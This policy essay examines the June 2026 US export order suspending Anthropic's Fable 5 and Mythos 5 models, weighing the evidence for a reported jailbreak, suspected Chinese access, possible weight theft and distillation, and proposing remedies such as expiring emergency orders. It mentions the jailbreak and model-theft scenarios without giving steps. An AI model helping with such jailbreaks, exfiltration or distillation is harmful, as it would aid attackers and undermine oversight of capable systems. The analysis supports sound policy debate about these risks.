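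A company faces a stricter test when it sells shares to the public than when it answers a congressman or a reporter. Its prospectus must not mislead investors about important risks, and describing something that has already happened as only a possibility can be misleading. In October 2024 the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million, partly because it had described cyberattacks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions. If Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that a foreign state "could" gain access to its models, and mentioned no past case, that would be better evidence against a known and serious intrusion than its reply to Semafor was. The company could still have missed an intrusion, or judged one too small to matter to investors.

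## How unconfirmed claims shape policy

When the US government restricted Mythos on 12 June 2026, nobody outside it could tell whether a China-linked group had really used the model, and officials may not have known either. Governments often have to act without proof, because the harm may be done by the time proof arrives. Acting on a doubtful claim can be rational, but it can also do a lot of damage without preventing any. Whether it is rational depends on how bad the harm would be, how much of it the action would prevent and how much damage the action would do.

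### A rule for acting without proof

Let p be the probability that the claim is true and L the loss if it is. Let r be the share of that loss that an action would avert, and C the cost of the action, which somebody pays whether or not the claim is true. On average, the action averts p × r × L. It is worth taking if that exceeds C, which gives the rule:

**act when p > C / (rL)**

C and L can be in any unit as long as it is the same one. The numbers in this table are invented.

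| Action | C | r | L | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close one suspect login | 0.01 | 0.2 | 50 | 0.1% |
| Shut the model down for everyone, when the group can only send prompts | 1 | 0.2 | 50 | 10% |
| The same shutdown, when the group has copied the weights | 1 | 0.05 | 50 | 40% |
| Shut the model down for three days, when the group can only send prompts | 0.15 | 0.2 | 50 | 1.5% |

A shutdown prevents much less harm once the group has copied the weights, because the group no longer needs an account to use the model. Someone who put the chance of Chinese access at 25% should support the full shutdown if the access was through prompts, but oppose it if the group had copied the weights.

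Copied weights would also raise L, because the thief could keep using the model for years. If L were 200 instead of 50, the 40% threshold would fall to 10%. But if an action would prevent almost no harm, the government should look for a different one, such as helping software makers fix flaws before the thief finds them.

Officials can lower the threshold almost as far as they like by naming a big enough loss. With L at 1,000 and r at 0.2, a probability of only 0.5% justifies the full shutdown, and officials could assign that probability from a rumour alone. L should include only the harm the group could do with Mythos beyond what it could do with models it can already get.

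Precautions that cause little disruption need very little evidence. Anthropic's decision to cut off SK Telecom, the South Korean carrier that the White House suspected of ties to China, was defensible even if the suspicion was weak. After that, a wider shutdown had to be justified by the further loss it would avert. If that further loss was 2% of L, the threshold for a shutdown would be 1 / (0.02 × 50), or 100%. A full shutdown makes more sense when officials suspect an intruder but don't know whose login the intruder is using.

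Actions that officials can reverse do less harm. The table assumes that a three-day shutdown has a cost of 0.05 a day and is long enough to find the intruder and lock it out. But some harm remains after the model returns. Nolan reported that politicians in France and Britain took the June order as a sign that their countries should not depend on AI that a foreign government can switch off.

The rule also depends on honest estimates. The officials who made them in June bore little of the burden, which fell mostly on Anthropic and its customers. When the grounds are secret, those affected can't correct a careless estimate by pointing out, for example, that a tip came from a competitor or that the suspected customer left a week ago.

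### The order and its legal basis

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter and carried by iTnews as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

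A person close to Anthropic had told WIRED that the letter did not mention China. Both accounts could be right if Lutnick cited only the regulation, which lists China among the countries it covers.

HEAL Security reported two legal grounds for Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies". The other is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets the department require an export licence if there is an unacceptable risk of a product ending up in "military-intelligence" use. Neither requires officials to find that a foreign spy agency has already used the product. Lutnick could therefore have issued the letter whether or not Semafor's claim was true, so the letter is not evidence for the claim.

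The order covered foreigners in the United States because American law treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export" to their home country. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explained that this rule fits AI awkwardly because a model's weights normally stay on servers in the United States and only the ability to use them crosses the border. It is debatable whether existing law clearly treats that as an export. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

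Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. It said that Fable had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. In the rule's terms, C was very large, and Anthropic had to carry out the order without being able to check p.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department, did such assessments. His testimony answers the complaint that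 officials simply took Amazon's word, but he did not say what the evaluation found.

Kessler also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the order and did not have to. The government had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. Skipping the review avoids delay in an emergency, but it also leaves out people who might have asked what the evidence was. The 2018 act also exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court.

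### The security experts' letter

On 14 June a group of security professionals published an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organised it. The letter had just over 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

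The signatories argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They wrote that the jailbreak only let people review code for flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could also do. If they were right, r was close to zero, because an attacker who lost Fable could switch to another model. The shutdown also weakened security, since defenders were using the same ability to find and fix flaws.

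This argument is stronger for Fable than for Mythos. SC Media quoted the signatories as calling Mythos-class models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. But Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos versions could turn a proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw is real, into a fully autonomous attack. A Chinese group with access to Mythos would have had that ability, and the availability of GPT-5.5 would not have made this much less serious. The signatories were responding to the government's public reason for the order, and most of them could not have known whether there was a secret one.

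### Jailbreak, Chinese access or the Pentagon

The jailbreak is the best-documented explanation for the order. Anthropic saw a demonstration of it, and David Sacks, the president's adviser, gave it as the reason. It also fits the timing. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable before its release, so something presumably changed in the three days that followed. Amazon's warning is more credible because it went against the company's financial interest. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* describes Amazon as Anthropic's largest investor and its cloud host, though Amazon also develops its own AI models.

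But a jailbreak of Fable does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. The approved organisations that used Mythos 5 did not need a jailbreak, so restricting them makes more sense if officials were worried about who was using it. This is weak evidence that the SK Telecom affair, or another worry about foreign access, played a part, since officials writing an order in one afternoon may have named both versions just to be safe.

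The third explanation is that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

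The government's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence against the idea that it was punishing Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic received an order instead, which could be a sign of hostility, but OpenAI agreed to its request, whereas Anthropic, by Sacks's account, had refused.

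The explanations are compatible. The jailbreak probably determined the timing, while the SK Telecom affair made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances. The Pentagon dispute may have reduced their patience further, though no public document yet shows that it did.

### The easing of the order

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and to their foreign employees, and its own foreign staff could use it. A source told Reuters that the list had more than 100 names. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable remained restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic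 had dealt with the jailbreak.

On 30 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned with new safeguards. A week later, Reuters reported that Mythos was still available only to some "trusted" American organisations. This is consistent with Lutnick's decision, because removing the requirement did not oblige Anthropic to sell to everyone, and the company had promised to work with the government on how it released the models.

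The quick easing of the order is weak evidence about whether a Chinese group had ever been inside Mythos. Officials would probably have eased the order if there had been no intruder, but they might also have done so after finding the intruder's login and closing it. If the suspicion was about SK Telecom, the company had already lost its access before the order began. The easing mainly suggests that officials no longer believed an unidentified group was getting in.

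Lifting the restrictions on Anthropic's customers is no evidence against a theft of the weights. Those restrictions can't affect a copy running on someone else's computers, so officials who knew of such a copy would have had little reason to keep them.

### From the April memorandum to the threat of sanctions

Accusations of distillation had begun to influence policy before June. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum about "industrial-scale" distillation. It named no company, according to Defense One (2026). He said the government would share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

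Most of these measures cost little, so they would be sensible even if the accusations were only partly true. The same applies to the AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill introduced in October that would have a federal agency develop voluntary standards for detecting distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

On 24 April the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had accused in February, and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security. The department may have had its own intelligence about the companies, but a government that received the warning could not have told whether it was based on US intelligence or on Anthropic's blog post.

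Sanctions would have much heavier consequences than sharing information. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* reported that, a few days after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine Chinese models for signs of theft and could impose sanctions if it found any. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* carried two posts from 22 July, in which Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and Bessent said he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklisting. Officials went from promising an examination to announcing its result within days, without publishing the evidence.

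Carrying out the threat would also have hurt American companies. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, had built its main model on one of Moonshot's, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Two days after the threat, Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that the three companies had signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on models with published weights. They have interests of their own, since Nvidia sells the chips that run such models and Meta publishes some of them.

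No sanctions on Moonshot appear to have followed by November, though the law probably did not prevent them. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling chips, citing a "significant risk" of the company "being or becoming involved" in diversion, Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. That standard does not require proof of smuggling, which Megaspeed denies.

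Diplomacy may shape the government's response more than evidence does. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June an interagency panel had approved blacklisting the companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The grounds for listing them may have had nothing to do with distillation. Still, in the same month the government shut down an American company's models within hours and left alone Chinese companies that its own panel wanted to blacklist. In both cases, the force of the government's response was a misleading guide to the strength of the evidence.

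### Beijing's response

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the threat of sanctions by saying that the accusations "lack any actual evidence". It promised "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed China's interests, in the translation published by CSET, but did not specify the measures. In September China again warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). Such threats add to C, since an American official considering sanctions has to consider how China might retaliate.

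Chinese officials had also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, three unnamed people told Reuters. One of them said officials had talked about treating the theft or leak of AI technology as a national security offence. Nothing had been decided when The Straits Times carried the report on 8 July as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The meetings took place before the accusation about Kimi K3, so they can't have been retaliation for it.

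Two of the people said that Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. Each government was therefore considering restrictions partly because it feared how the other might use the same model. Restrictions may also increase suspicion, because they make it harder for foreign governments to learn what a model can do or who is using it.

### Questions from Congress

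The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked what the factual basis for the order was, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the restrictions. They also noted that the law requires an interagency process and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Kessler's later point about is-informed letters only partly answers this, because the order reportedly relied on the emerging-technology section as well as the military-intelligence regulation.

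On 30 September Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to five companies asking about attempts to steal their models' weights. The most useful answers would describe each company's monitoring and how far back its logs go. No replies appear to have been published by early December.

Khanna's letters have no force without a committee's subpoena, but subpoenas may become more likely. Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that incoming committee chairs had promised investigations of AI companies and of the government's ties to them. An investigation could obtain the evidence behind the June order. It could also become another partisan dispute, with each side quoting selectively.

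### Acting too late and believing too soon

People who want early action often point to Huawei, as the chairmen of two House committees did in a November report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that Huawei's equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The chairmen fear the same will happen with Chinese AI models.

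The argument is even stronger for stolen weights, because no amount of money would get them back. Proof may also stay secret to protect its source. A government that acted only on evidence it could show in court would not respond to the most skilful thieves.

Huawei is a less useful comparison for the Mythos claim. Carriers were known to have installed Huawei's equipment, and the argument was about what China might do with it. With Mythos, it is unclear whether the intrusion happened.

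The opposite worry is that people forget a claim was unproven once policy depends on it. Xiao Qian, a Chinese security scholar quoted by ASIS International, wrote that such beliefs shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not". She was writing about a House report on Chinese AI that described the use of American models through resellers and relay software as "state-adjacent", a term even vaguer than "state-linked". Her criticism could still be right even though it benefits China's government.

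For example, one of the five findings in the November House report is that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models. Toner's testimony to the Senate was much more cautious about how much distillation contributed. The report has a classified annex, which may contain better evidence, but readers without access to it can't tell whether the finding is based on new information or just leaves out the uncertainty.

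Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September after research jobs there and at OpenAI, made similar use of a claim about spies. He said in an interview that he was 90% sure China had spies in both companies, and used this to argue that pulling further ahead would not help America much, because China could steal the progress. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*, a Romanian report on the interview, gives no evidence for the figure and quotes Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, calling the statement irresponsible.

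Coxon may be right, since AI companies are obvious targets. But employers who treated his guess as fact would first harm researchers from China, who make up 38% of the top AI specialists working in the United States, by one think tank's count.

A government may be right to act on a 10% chance that a report is true, but acting does not make the report more likely to be true. If officials later cited the June order as proof that China had Mythos, they would be using their own precaution as evidence.

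### Possible remedies

One remedy is to show the secret evidence to people who can question it. The four House members offered to attend a classified roundtable, where they could ask what the suspicion was based on. They could not repeat the answer in public, though, and might hear only the government's side. The briefing would be more useful if cleared Anthropic staff also attended, because they could say whether the alleged access was technically possible.

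Independent investigators could compare the intelligence with Anthropic's logs and publish a conclusion, such as "unlikely, with high confidence", without revealing the sources. This work needs people who investigate intrusions, whereas the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests what models can do. The investigators would also have to start quickly. Anthropic requires customer data from Fable to be kept for 30 days, so records from the days before the shutdown could have been gone by mid-July unless someone preserved them.

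Investigators would need the trust of both sides, which would be hard to win during a dispute. The government could also share information with the companies. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who criticised the companies' security, argued that they needed access to classified threat assessments, according to Gupta. A company that has been told what kind of intruder to look for is more likely to find one, or to have good grounds for saying there was none.

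Congress could also make emergency orders expire unless officials produce evidence. The rule for acting without proof supports this because the total cost of a shutdown grows every day. If the cost is 0.05 a day, with r at 0.2 and L at 50, a three-day order needs a probability above 1.5%, but a 60-day order needs one above 30%. Officials could therefore act at once on a suspicion, then have to show a judge or a cleared panel stronger evidence to continue. The security experts made a related request, that companies get "appropriate time" to fix a problem before the government enforces a restriction (Defense One, 2026).

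The American AI Security Act, introduced in the House on 10 November, has a deadline of this kind. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a powerful new model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline. But the review would come before release, so the deadline would not limit an order against a model already on sale.

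The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after certain incidents. Companies that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). An expiry date would suit a power that large.

The main objection to expiry dates is that intelligence work can take months. An intruder might also stay inactive until an order lapsed. Renewals would help, but a panel that heard only from the government might approve them routinely, which is a common complaint about the secret court that authorises American intelligence surveillance. To make renewal a real test, Congress would probably have to appoint someone with a security clearance to argue against it.
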